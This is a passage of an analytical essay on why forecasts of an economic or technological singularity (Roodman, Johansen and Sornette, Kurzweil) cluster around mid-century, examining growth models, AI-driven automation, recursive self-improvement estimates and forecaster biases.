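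Davidson examined when GWP growth would reach 30% a year, which happens several years before GWP becomes infinite in the model. Growth has to double about 1.8 times to rise from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. By starting at 7%, the model skips the slower half of these doublings. The table shows the effect of starting from lower growth rates. The middle column applies the years-left rule with a B of 0.55, and the last column gives the medians from Davidson's simulations.

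| Growth in 2020 | 30% growth, simple hyperbola | 30% growth, Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 to 2140 |

Davidson gives the adjusted models more weight than the original for the next few decades, but he doesn't claim that they are better. If growth has been unusually slow in recent decades, starting from the recent rate will make the forecast too late.

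The forecasts depend on whether slow growth since the 1960s was bad luck or evidence of a change. Roodman's equation treats it as bad luck. In the equation, a shock changes the level of output, and growth then continues at the rate appropriate to the new level, so only repeated bad shocks could keep growth below that rate for sixty years. A century-long pause would therefore require some lasting influence on growth that the model leaves out. The model's errors also come in runs, which suggests that something is missing.

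Roodman intends his model to supplement ordinary forecasts, not replace them. This is a fair defence of studying the long record, but it doesn't justify assuming that growth will return at once to the rate the curve requires.

Some of the shortfall could be a measurement problem, since new products are hard to value in GDP statistics. For example, nobody could buy a smartphone at any price in 1990. Davidson doubts that this explains much. Statistics for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries missed new products too, and what people say they would pay for free services such as email is too little to make a large difference.

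Roodman's predicted date is easier to test than the idea that the slowdown is a pause. If GWP is still growing by 3% a year in 2040, the years-left rule will give a date of around 2100 for the infinity, far outside Roodman's range. Roodman doesn't say how long the pause should last, so more decades of steady growth would make the idea less plausible without contradicting it.

### Richer, with fewer children

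Many growth economists, including Charles Jones, think the acceleration ended because Kremer's feedback between people and ideas stopped working. During the demographic transition, families in richer societies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. Federico and Tena credit the demographer Frank Notestein, writing in 1945, with the view that rapid population growth was a temporary imbalance between an era of high birth and death rates and an era of low ones.

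Davidson dates the break to about 1880. World population growth nevertheless kept rising until the 1960s, because death rates in poorer countries fell before birth rates did. Growth in income per person in the leading economies had stopped increasing by about 1900, but GWP growth rose until about 1960 as other countries caught up.

A small change to the equations for population and technology shows what is at stake. Let technology A improve through the work of L people:

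dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^θ

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much additional people help, and θ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If better technology also makes population grow faster, A and L can become infinite together, as in Johansen and Sornette's model. Suppose instead that population grows at a fixed rate n, whatever happens to technology. With θ below 1, the growth rate of technology then settles at

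g = λ·n/(1 − θ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because people inside the model produce the technology, but population growth from outside the model sets its long-run pace. With λ = 1 and θ = −1, technology grows 1% a year if the population grows 2%, and 0.4% if population growth falls to 0.8%. With a constant population, technology still improves, but its growth rate gradually approaches zero. None of these cases produces a singularity.

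This theory can explain both the early acceleration and the later steady growth. According to Roodman, Jones has gone furthest in matching such a model to historical data, with estimates of population and income going back to 25,000 BCE. Another model, by Oded Galor and David Weil, links fertility, education, technology and land, and accounts for the age of subsistence, the industrial revolution and the demographic transition. Under Roodman's equation, by contrast, the last part of the record has to count as a deviation.

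Davidson makes the same objection to Roodman's model. The model's only variable is GWP, but Roodman justifies it with a larger model in which more output yields more people. Davidson accepts that output could become infinite even with a constant population, but this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with a century of steady growth in the richest countries.

Roodman answers that his larger model allows for falling birth rates, and that American incomes kept growing steadily while population growth slowed. Growth economists can reply to the second point that discoveries depend on the number of researchers, not the number of Americans. The number of researchers kept growing roughly exponentially because a growing share of people went into research and more countries took part. This explains the American record, but the share of people in research can't exceed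 100%, and the United Nations expects population to stop growing this century. On this theory, growth in income per person should eventually fall, though it could stay level for decades first.

The record since 1960 supports this reading best of the three. The theory would be wrong if income per person in the richest countries accelerated for several decades while the number of researchers grew no faster. A similar acceleration after machines had taken over much of the research would not count against it, because the machines would be doing the work of additional researchers.

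## Whether AI could restore the acceleration

If Kremer's feedback between people and ideas stopped because richer families had fewer children, machines that can do people's work might restart it. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human task at a lower cost. A society can use its output to build robots, so more output would again mean more workers, and more workers would produce more ideas, regardless of family size. Software that could replace researchers and office workers would have a similar effect.

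### The condition for explosive growth

Suppose machines do all the research and a share α of the other work:

Y = A·M^α·L^(1−α)

dM/dt = s·Y

dA/dt = c·M^λ·A^θ

Y is output, A is technology, M is the number of machines and L is a fixed number of people. The constants s and c are positive. As in semi-endogenous growth, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and θ how past discoveries affect new ones. Output and technology reach infinity at a finite date, a mathematical singularity, if

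θ + λ/(1 − α) > 1

To see why, suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, society spends part of the increase on machines, and the machines raise output again. The number of machines ends up 1/(1 − α)% higher, which speeds up research by λ/(1 − α)%. The better technology also changes the speed of research directly, by θ%. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, the growth rate of technology rises as technology improves.

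The table gives the left-hand side of the condition with λ at 1. Growth is explosive where the value is above 1.

| Share of work done by machines (α) | θ = −1 | θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 |

If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster (θ = −3), machines have to do more than three quarters of the work, instead of more than half, for growth to explode. If they do nearly all of it, growth explodes in either case. Davidson similarly concludes from a range of published growth models that, with realistic parameter values, diminishing returns to research don't prevent explosive growth once AI can replace workers in every job.

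AI could restore the mechanism behind the hyperbolic models, but the singularity could still come later than they predict. Suppose machines restored Roodman's scale elasticity (B) of 0.55 in 2035, when gross world product (GWP) was growing by 3% a year. The years-left rule would then put the infinity in about 2096. For it to arrive by 2047, B would have to be about 2.8. A value that high is possible, since a factory can make a machine much faster than parents can raise a worker, but it can't be estimated from the historical record.

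### Tasks that machines can't do

The formula for output assumes that extra machines can always make up for a shortage of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as a continuation of the automation that began with textile looms and steam engines, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, when extra machines can't make up for the shortage, growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

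Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and machines can do nine of them. Even if the machines are a million times faster than people, the product still takes an hour of human work, so output per person can rise at most tenfold. As the automated tasks get cheaper, most spending goes to the hour that people still work. This is a form of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who studied why services such as live performance become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

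In Aghion and colleagues' model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays faster in this model only if machines keep taking over new tasks, and a single essential task left to people rules out an explosion. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls such tasks weak links. He points out that today's desktop computer user has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive.

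In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus uses aircraft pilots to show how much the last task matters. Cutting the number of pilots in an aircraft from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to zero makes output per pilot infinite.

The bottleneck argument is strong against a mathematical singularity, because a bottleneck can rule out infinite output, but it is much weaker against a few decades of extraordinary growth. If people continued to do 1% of the work, output per person could still rise up to a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year.

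### A one-in-ten chance by 2100

Davidson asked in 2021 how likely GWP was to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He weighed the steady growth of the richest economies since 1900 against the much longer acceleration of world output, and used growth theory to judge which record was the better guide. He thinks it about 75% likely that the semi-endogenous theory explains the steady growth, so he expects growth to slow as population levels off unless advanced AI is developed.

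He puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does.

To judge when AI might arrive, he drew on several estimates of the chance of human-level AI or full automation by 2080. His own earlier study of comparable technologies gave 15%. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, who started from the computing power of the brain, estimated about 70%. A survey of AI researchers gave 30% or 60%, depending on the wording of the question. The other factor is his judgement about bottlenecks, which he says he had spent very little time on. The long GWP record makes the mechanism more believable, but the chance of an explosion by a given year depends mainly on when advanced AI arrives.

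Economists who forecast long-run growth did not expect it to become explosive. In the survey Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. He replies that respondents were shown growth rates only for the twentieth century, and that the survey included no question about explosive growth. They also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. These are good reasons not to treat the survey as decisive, although economists who had heard the argument for explosive growth might still have rejected it.

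Another objection is that no large economy has come close to growing 30% a year. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018 by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson answers that growth has risen far above its earlier range in the past. But the last tenfold increase in the growth rate took about five centuries.

Physical and social delays are harder to dismiss. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, and many power stations take longer than that to plan and build. Mining, regulation, laboratory experiments and people's reluctance to change their habits could also slow growth. Davidson expects enormous incentives to remove such obstacles, and thinks only one country would need to succeed. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, and calls the arguments on both sides speculative.

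### Six tests on American data

If machines were beginning to replace people throughout the economy, economic statistics should show it. Nordhaus devised tests for this in a paper he finished drafting in January 2017 and published in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

His theory depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on computers and software as these get cheaper. Growth then speeds up, because this "information capital" helps to produce more of itself. If the elasticity is below 1, the share shrinks, and slowly improving inputs such as labour limit how fast the economy grows.

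In a simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, held the number of workers constant and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth became enormous after about 70 years. Wage growth reached 200% a year in year 80, even though workers received a vanishing share of income. The growth rate in the model eventually rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential and stays finite at every date. Nordhaus dates the "singularity" to the point where economic growth passes 20% a year.

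| What the test measures | American evidence | Result | Date for 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the elasticity between capital and labour exceeds 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Whether productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | – |
| Whether capital's share of income is rising | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100 |
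| Whether capital is growing ever faster than output | Overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
| Whether information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though not for computer equipment recently | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Whether faulty statistics hide rapid growth | No broad surge in industries that use information technology | Negative | – |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests are weakly positive, and four are negative or ambiguous. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives 80% of income. He arrived at the date of 2100 by extending the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line until it reached 80%. The date could shift by 20 years either way, depending on which years he used to measure the trend. His summary table puts the same event about 100 years away, which would be nearer 2117.

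He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper, which would raise average growth. Across 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012, the categories with the fastest price falls took a slightly smaller share over time. This lowered total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, even a strong shift towards goods that are getting cheaper would raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

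The tests are good evidence that the process had not taken hold by about 2015, but they are much less useful for predicting when it might. Extending the trend in capital's share in a straight line leaves out the acceleration that the theory predicts, and the share can rise for unrelated reasons, such as higher income from housing. Davidson accepts the results as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years of 2021, but thinks they are weak evidence about later decades. Even this limited conclusion counts against Roodman's median of 2047, because his curve passes 30% growth several years before it reaches infinity.

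### Feedback in AI research

Later work has tried to measure the feedback in AI itself, where it should appear earliest. The GATE model (2025), from the research institute Epoch, follows the whole loop, in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The model's dates for rapid growth depend heavily on how much computing power would automate every task, which nobody has measured and users have to assume.

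Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, focus on a smaller loop, in which better AI helps researchers find better algorithms and better algorithms produce better AI. They ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. For that to happen, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, after counting every path through the loop. The condition for the whole economy is similar.

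They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Each extra point corresponds to algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort produces about 1% more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive.

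To see whether it does, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the earlier model had roughly no effect on productivity. For the recent effect, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. A self-sustaining loop would have needed 15% per point, or a roughly tenfold gain overall.

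Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is too high. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect has been growing. If productivity had doubled over the latest four points alone, for example, the current figure would be 19%.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate in their list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation can't show with any confidence whether AI companies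 have passed the threshold, and it is useful mainly because it identifies what they would need to measure.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, so researchers with better ideas might still have to wait for chips to test them. AI might also improve some algorithms quickly while others become the bottleneck, producing a spurt of progress that soon fades. Cunningham and colleagues also mention political limits, noting that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

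### Little effect on output so far

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making software run faster, from broad abilities that raise output in most industries. Machines learn more easily when they can check their answers, as in programming and mathematics. AI could therefore get rapidly better at improving AI while making little difference to hospitals or building sites.

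Engineers at Anthropic added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. By contrast, when Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives outside the AI industry for a 2026 working paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to add 1.4% to productivity and 0.8% to output over the next three years.

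An extra 0.8% over three years adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, a tiny part of the increase needed to go from about 3% to 30%. Consumers appear to value chatbots at far more than AI companies earn from them, and GDP leaves out that difference. But the hyperbolic models forecast measured output, which AI has not yet raised noticeably.

### Forecasts from AI progress

Forecasts based on AI progress run from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Forecasters surveyed by the research group METR in 2025 were more cautious about the pace. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that AI's effective computing power would be growing three times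 as fast by 2029. Cotra had earlier given about a 50% chance by 2050 of AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year. Kurzweil's 2029 date is for human-level AI, a different milestone from these. None of these forecasts confirms Roodman's 2047 or Johansen and Sornette's 2052, which come from fitting curves to historical output, population and share prices. An AI system could design its successor in 2028 while GWP kept growing by 3% a year, and a slower arrival of AI would not by itself show that the historical curves were wrong.

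## Why the dates fall close together

Kurzweil's 2045, Roodman's median of 2047 and Johansen and Sornette's 2052 fall within seven years, although they refer to different events. Similar methods have also produced dates far outside that range. In the table, "infinite" means that the model's formula has a mathematical singularity.

| Model | Quantity | Last year of data | Event predicted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
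| Von Foerster and his students | World population | 1958 | Population becomes infinite | 2026 |
| Korotayev, with Panov's milestones | Milestones per year | 1991 | Rate becomes infinite | 2027 |
| Korotayev, with Modis's milestones | Milestones per year | 1995 | Rate becomes infinite | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Computation per $1,000 | about 2000 | One year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains; nothing becomes infinite | 2045 |
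| Roodman | Gross world product (GWP) | 2019 | GWP becomes infinite | 2047 (median) |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population and the Dow | 1999 | Change of regime | 2052 ± 10 |
| Johansen and Sornette, without waves | S&P share index | 2000 | Index becomes infinite | 2067 |
| Johansen and Sornette, without waves | World population | 1998 | Population becomes infinite | 2078 |
| Nottale and colleagues | Economic crises | 1975 | Time between crises shrinks to zero | 2080 ± 30 |
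| Roodman | World population | 2019 | Population becomes infinite | 2175 (median) |

Other predicted dates have already passed. Hanson's best simple hyperbola for GWP became infinite in 2004, and Korotayev's in 2005. When Roodman fitted his equation to DeLong's GWP series, the median predicted date was 2022.

### A few decades ahead

Under the years-left rule, the time to the critical date is 1/(B × growth rate), where B is the scale elasticity. Most estimates of B for population and output lie between 0.5 and 1. The critical date is 20 years away if B is 1 and growth is 5% a year, and 100 years away if B is 0.5 and growth is 2%. Any B in this range, combined with growth of 2% to 5%, therefore gives a date within 100 years, whatever the ancient data look like.

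This rule explains why nobody fitted a hyperbola to output and got the year 2500, but it allows a range of 80 years, so it doesn't explain why the dates fall around 2050 in particular.

Roodman's date is also earlier than the one the rule gives for actual growth. With a B of 0.55, reaching infinity in 2047 would require GWP to have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019, 28 years earlier. It grew by 2.9% that year. At 3%, the date would be about 2080.

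The next table shows the growth that other fits required when their data ended. It compares this with average growth over the last decade of each fit's data, or since 1950 for von Foerster, using the figures in Roodman's paper. For Roodman's fits, it treats the median as the critical time of a simple hyperbola. For Johansen and Sornette's fit with waves, it uses only the trend.

| Fit | Date | B | Years left | Growth required | Actual growth |
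|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, population | 2026 | 1.01 | 69 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Johansen and Sornette, population with waves | 2056 | 0.72 | 58 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Johansen and Sornette, population without waves | 2078 | 0.53 | 80 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Roodman, GWP to 2000 | 2031 | 0.60 | 31 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Roodman, GWP to 2019 | 2047 | 0.55 | 28 | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Roodman, GWP to 2019 with annual data | 2073 | 0.43 | 54 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
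| Roodman, population to 2019 | 2175 | 0.56 | 156 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Every fit that puts the singularity between 2031 and 2078 requires faster growth than the world actually had. The only fit that matches recent growth reaches infinity in 2175.

Johansen and Sornette's two population fits give the same growth rate at the end of the data, even though their singularity dates are 22 years apart. A lower B offsets the later date, so the growth rate at one moment isn't enough to tell which fit is right.

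### Slower decades, later dates

While the growth rate stays constant, the critical time moves one year later every year, and it moves faster if the growth rate falls. With B at 0.55, a fall in the growth rate from 3% to 2.5% over ten years makes the critical time 22 years later.

The table applies the years-left rule to each decade since 1950, counting from the middle of the decade. B is 0.55 for GWP, as in Roodman's preferred fit, and 1 for population, as in Kremer's theory.

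| Period | GWP growth | Date for GWP | Population growth | Date for population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | 1995 | 1.9% | 2009 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9% | 2002 | 1.9% | 2017 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2023 | 1.8% | 2029 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0% | 2045 | 1.7% | 2043 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 2055 | 1.4% | 2065 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 2053 | 1.2% | 2086 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 2066 | 1.1% | 2102 |

In about sixty years, the projected date for infinite gross world product moved 71 years later, and the date for infinite population moved 93 years later. A forecaster using this rule in 1970 would have expected both early in the twenty-first century. Only one using data from the 1980s or 1990s would have put both near the middle of the century.

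Fits to the whole record behave in much the same way. Johansen and Sornette's population date moved from 2034 to 2062 as they extended the end of their data from 1970 to October 1999. Roodman's median moved from 2031 to 2047 when he added the years from 2000 to 2019. Slower growth affects such fits twice, by lowering both the current growth rate and the estimate of B, which fell from 0.60 to 0.55 in Roodman's case.

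Johansen and Sornette found it "quite remarkable" that population, world GDP and six share indices shared roughly the same critical time. Applied to data from the 1980s, the simple rule gives nearly the same year for population and world GDP. The two dates are ten years apart with data from the 1990s, when Johansen and Sornette's data ended, and 36 years apart with data from the 2010s. Other values of B would shift these dates, but the gap would still have widened, because population growth has fallen since the 1990s while world GDP growth has not.

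### The same historical figures

Models that use the same figures will share some errors. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's GDP series, which Hanson sent them. Hanson also used it for his sequence of growth modes, and Roodman used it to check his results.

According to Roodman, DeLong built his series on Maddison's figures for 1820 to 1992. For earlier dates, DeLong inferred incomes from Kremer's population figures, which came from McEvedy and Jones for 10,000 BCE to 1900. Roodman's preferred series also takes population from McEvedy and Jones up to 1400, and then from Maddison, who generally preferred their estimates too.

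Newer compilations of population estimates add less information than one might expect. HYDE, a database used by climate modellers, cites McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci for the centuries before modern statistics. Roodman found no sign that HYDE contains new information, and Livi-Bacci appears to have copied an earlier author. The United Nations population series that Johansen and Sornette used differs more from the rest, at least at its start in the year 0, where its figure is much higher.

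Population and output also grew nearly in proportion before the nineteenth century. In Roodman's data, GWP doubled about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and population growth accounts for more than seven of those doublings. A hyperbola that fits ancient population will therefore fit ancient output. Roodman points out that early output is easier to estimate because most people lived barely above subsistence. Since 1820, rising income per person has contributed more doublings than population growth has.

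The six share indices also overlap, so they are far from six independent tests. The Dow and the S&P both track large American companies, and the EAFE index includes Europe, which has its own index in the paper.

Shared data explains the models' agreement on the shape of the curve much better than their agreement on the date. DeLong's series gave a singularity date of 2004 with Hanson's hyperbola and 2022 with Roodman's equation, while Johansen and Sornette considered it compatible with 2040, 2050 and 2060. The same figures can therefore produce dates more than 50 years apart, depending on the formula and the fitting method.

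### Choosing among fits

Johansen and Sornette's straight-line plots could support only the dates they had chosen beforehand, all between 2030 and 2060. They published no plots for 2080 or 2100, so the good fits show that mid-century dates are possible, but not that they fit the data better than later ones.

One of these trial dates, 2050, also appears in a plot by Hanson, which Johansen and Sornette describe as a reasonable straight line with oscillations around it. They also thank him for useful discussions. The two sets of plots are not independent findings of 2050, whether or not Johansen and Sornette took the date from him.

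Johansen and Sornette had to choose among competing solutions when they let the computer search for the date. The population fit with waves gave 2056 and 2079. For the Dow, they kept only five of the many solutions, and the three with almost equal errors gave 2053, 2046 and 2067. The table shows the gap between the population and Dow dates for each pair of solutions.

| | Dow in 2046 | Dow in 2053 | Dow in 2067 |
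|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 2056 | 10 years | 3 years | 11 years |
| Population in 2079 | 33 years | 26 years | 12 years |

The published pair of dates, 2056 and 2053, is the closest of the six. Johansen and Sornette chose each solution for its small error, and the Dow solution also for its typical parameters, so they may not have been looking for a match. But a reader who sees only the chosen pair will think the two records agree more closely than they do.

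Roodman had a similar choice among four versions of his GWP series, which gave medians of 2041, 2047, 2060 and 2073. He mildly preferred the one that gave 2047, for reasons unrelated to other people's forecasts. If he had preferred annual data after 1950 and kept the same starting point, his median would have been 2073, and few people would have compared it with Kurzweil's 2045.

### Kurzweil's threshold

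None of this applies to Kurzweil's date, which comes from the price of computation and requires no hyperbola. In his 2001 essay, he describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", although growth rates remain finite. An exponential curve has no such phase of its own, because the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, drawing the graph a thousand times taller moves the apparent turn about ten years earlier. His double exponential, whose growth rate keeps rising, has no special date either.

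Kurzweil therefore needs a threshold, and he chose the year in which new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. His other forecasts show how little the date depends on the exact figure. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), quotes four of them:

| Computing capacity | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
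| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

In Kurzweil's projection, the price of computing power equal to one human brain falls from $1,000 to one cent in 14 years. The same drop later takes 10 years for computing power equal to all human brains. Each drop is five factors of ten, so a factor of ten takes 2.8 years at first and 2 years later. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 2.3 years per factor of ten around 2045.

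At that rate, a thousandfold error in the estimate of a brain's capacity or of annual spending on computers moves Kurzweil's date of 2045 by only about seven years, so the date is stable even though these inputs are very uncertain.

Kurzweil could also have chosen a different threshold. If he had used a million times human capacity instead of a billion, his curve would put the singularity in about 2038, and a trillion would put it in about 2052. He gives no reason for preferring a billion to either, and the other two forecasts fall within this range of dates. Almost any large round number would probably have given a date close to theirs on this curve.

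The stability of Kurzweil's date also depends on computing power growing as fast as he expected. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, each factor of ten takes more than eight years. A thousandfold error would then move the date by 25 years. Like the other dates, Kurzweil's depends heavily on recent growth, but he has kept it at 2045 even though growth has been slower than he needs.

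### Dates within a lifetime

Another explanation is that people predict great changes for a time when they hope to be alive. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls this the Maes–Garreau law, after the MIT Media Lab researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly explains that some of Maes's colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, Maes collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

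Garreau noticed the same hope in people's predictions about other technologies. Kelly generalised this, claiming that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He thinks this is partly wishful thinking and partly because people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place the future they can imagine before it.

Kelly's own evidence is weak. He collected all the singularity predictions he could find and reports that in half of them the forecaster would still be alive on the predicted date, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. That is not a majority, even though the assumption gives a 40-year-old forecaster another 60 years, enough for nearly any medium-term prediction to count.

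Kelly also noticed that people expected many large changes around 2040, including the singularity, cheap computers as powerful as a brain and a peak in world population. He connected this with the baby-boom generation, most of whom would be dead by then. The United Nations now expects population to peak in the mid-2080s, so at least one of these dates has moved well beyond the boomers' lifetimes.

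A better test compares people of different ages. If forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes, older forecasters should predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested this on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of predictions of human-level AI. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which means age explained about 0.03% of the variation.

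Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. AI Impacts reports that they used a different method on an earlier version of the same collection and also found evidence against a substantial Maes–Garreau effect.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They also found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from past predictions that had failed.

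*AI timeline predictions*, a post about these results, suggests a reason for such a waiting time. A forecast of 20 to 30 years is close enough for people to care about, but the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it. A commenter thought a shorter period would be enough, since few people check old predictions, and noted that 15 to 25 years fitted the post's data better.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 fits the pattern of predictions set about 20 years ahead, because it was 24 years away when he published his 2005 book. The three mid-century dates don't fit it. When first published, Kurzweil's was 40 years away, Johansen and Sornette's was 51 and Roodman's was 27. Kurzweil has also kept his singularity date for two decades, whereas someone who always wanted the singularity to be 20 years away would have had to change it.

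The Maes–Garreau effect could still have influenced Kurzweil. AI Impacts notes that wishful thinking should be stronger for events that might save the forecaster's life, and human-level AI on its own wouldn't do that. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to merge with the intelligence they created, which is much closer to what Maes's colleagues hoped for. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would turn 97 in 2045, which is within the lifespan Kelly assumed but long past the age of seventy that Maes used.

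The wish to live to see the singularity is a poor explanation of the other dates. Nobody would hope to see von Foerster's doomsday, when the population becomes infinite, and its date fell on what would have been his 115th birthday. Johansen and Sornette's change of regime might be a collapse. Roodman calculated his median from an equation and doesn't treat it as his own prediction.

### Which forecasts people compare

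People who write about the singularity, in any sense of the word, tend to collect forecasts that agree. Johansen and Sornette wrote that their results confirmed and extended von Foerster's, although his date was 2026 and theirs was 2052. They also welcomed Nottale and colleagues' date of 2080. If dates 54 years apart both count as support, almost any forecast for the twenty-first century would have counted too.

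Johansen and Sornette cited further work as evidence of acceleration, including Kapitza's study of population and a study that found European scientific output had grown faster than exponentially since the sixteenth century. This work supports the claim that many things have accelerated, but it supports a critical time near 2052 only if it gives a similar date.

Older work can lead to very different singularity dates. According to Roodman, François Meyer argued in 1947 that upswings in human development had begun in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The intervals are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, they would reach zero in about 2190. Four dates are far too few for a forecast, but the pattern is as regular as some that led to earlier singularity dates.

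Forecasts also drop out of the comparison once their dates pass. The hyperbolas that became infinite in 2004 and 2005 are now cited as failures, while those with later dates are still discussed, so a list of open forecasts will always begin in the near future.

Selection can have a large effect. If someone picked ten dates at random between 2020 and 2100, the chance that some three of them would fall within seven years of one another is more than 70%. If only three dates had ever been calculated, and they were random over the same period, the chance would be about 2%. The actual chance lies somewhere between these figures, because some of the models are better known than others and all three would have attracted attention anyway.

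### The case for a common cause

The best argument that the dates reflect something real comes from growth theory. If population, technology and capital all speed one another up, they can reach infinity only at the same time. Johansen and Sornette use this to explain why they found roughly the same date in population and share prices. On this view, their choice of data should hardly matter, and another researcher with a different series and a better statistical method should get a similar answer, as Roodman did.

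The long record gives this argument some further support. With B at 0.55, GWP growth between 1700 and 1820 implies an infinity in about 2110, and growth between 1820 and 1870 implies 2061. An observer in the middle of the eighteenth century could have made a forecast close to some modern ones. Growth then sped up enough by the 1950s to bring the date forward to 1995. If growth had been steady, the date would have moved later as the years passed.

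This is evidence of acceleration in the industrial era, but it is less impressive than it looks because the observer would have needed to know B, and the value of 0.55 comes from data that include the next two centuries. The slow growth of the seventeenth century would have given a date of about 3090.

A rough calculation suggests that the agreement on the critical time adds little evidence for a common process. If there were no such process, and Roodman's date were equally likely to fall anywhere between 2020 and 2100, it would still have a 25% chance of falling within ten years of 2052.

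Suppose both models estimate the same real critical time. Their estimates would still differ because each contains errors. Roodman's median has a standard error of 8 years. For Johansen and Sornette, a standard error of 20 years is reasonable, given how their method performs on artificial data. With errors of that size, the two dates would have about a 36% chance of falling within ten years of each other.

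The agreement is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with a common process as without one. Someone who gave a common process a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to about 59%. Treating Johansen and Sornette's ± 10 years as a standard error would give 69% instead. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculation doesn't account for the overlap in data or the choice among fits.

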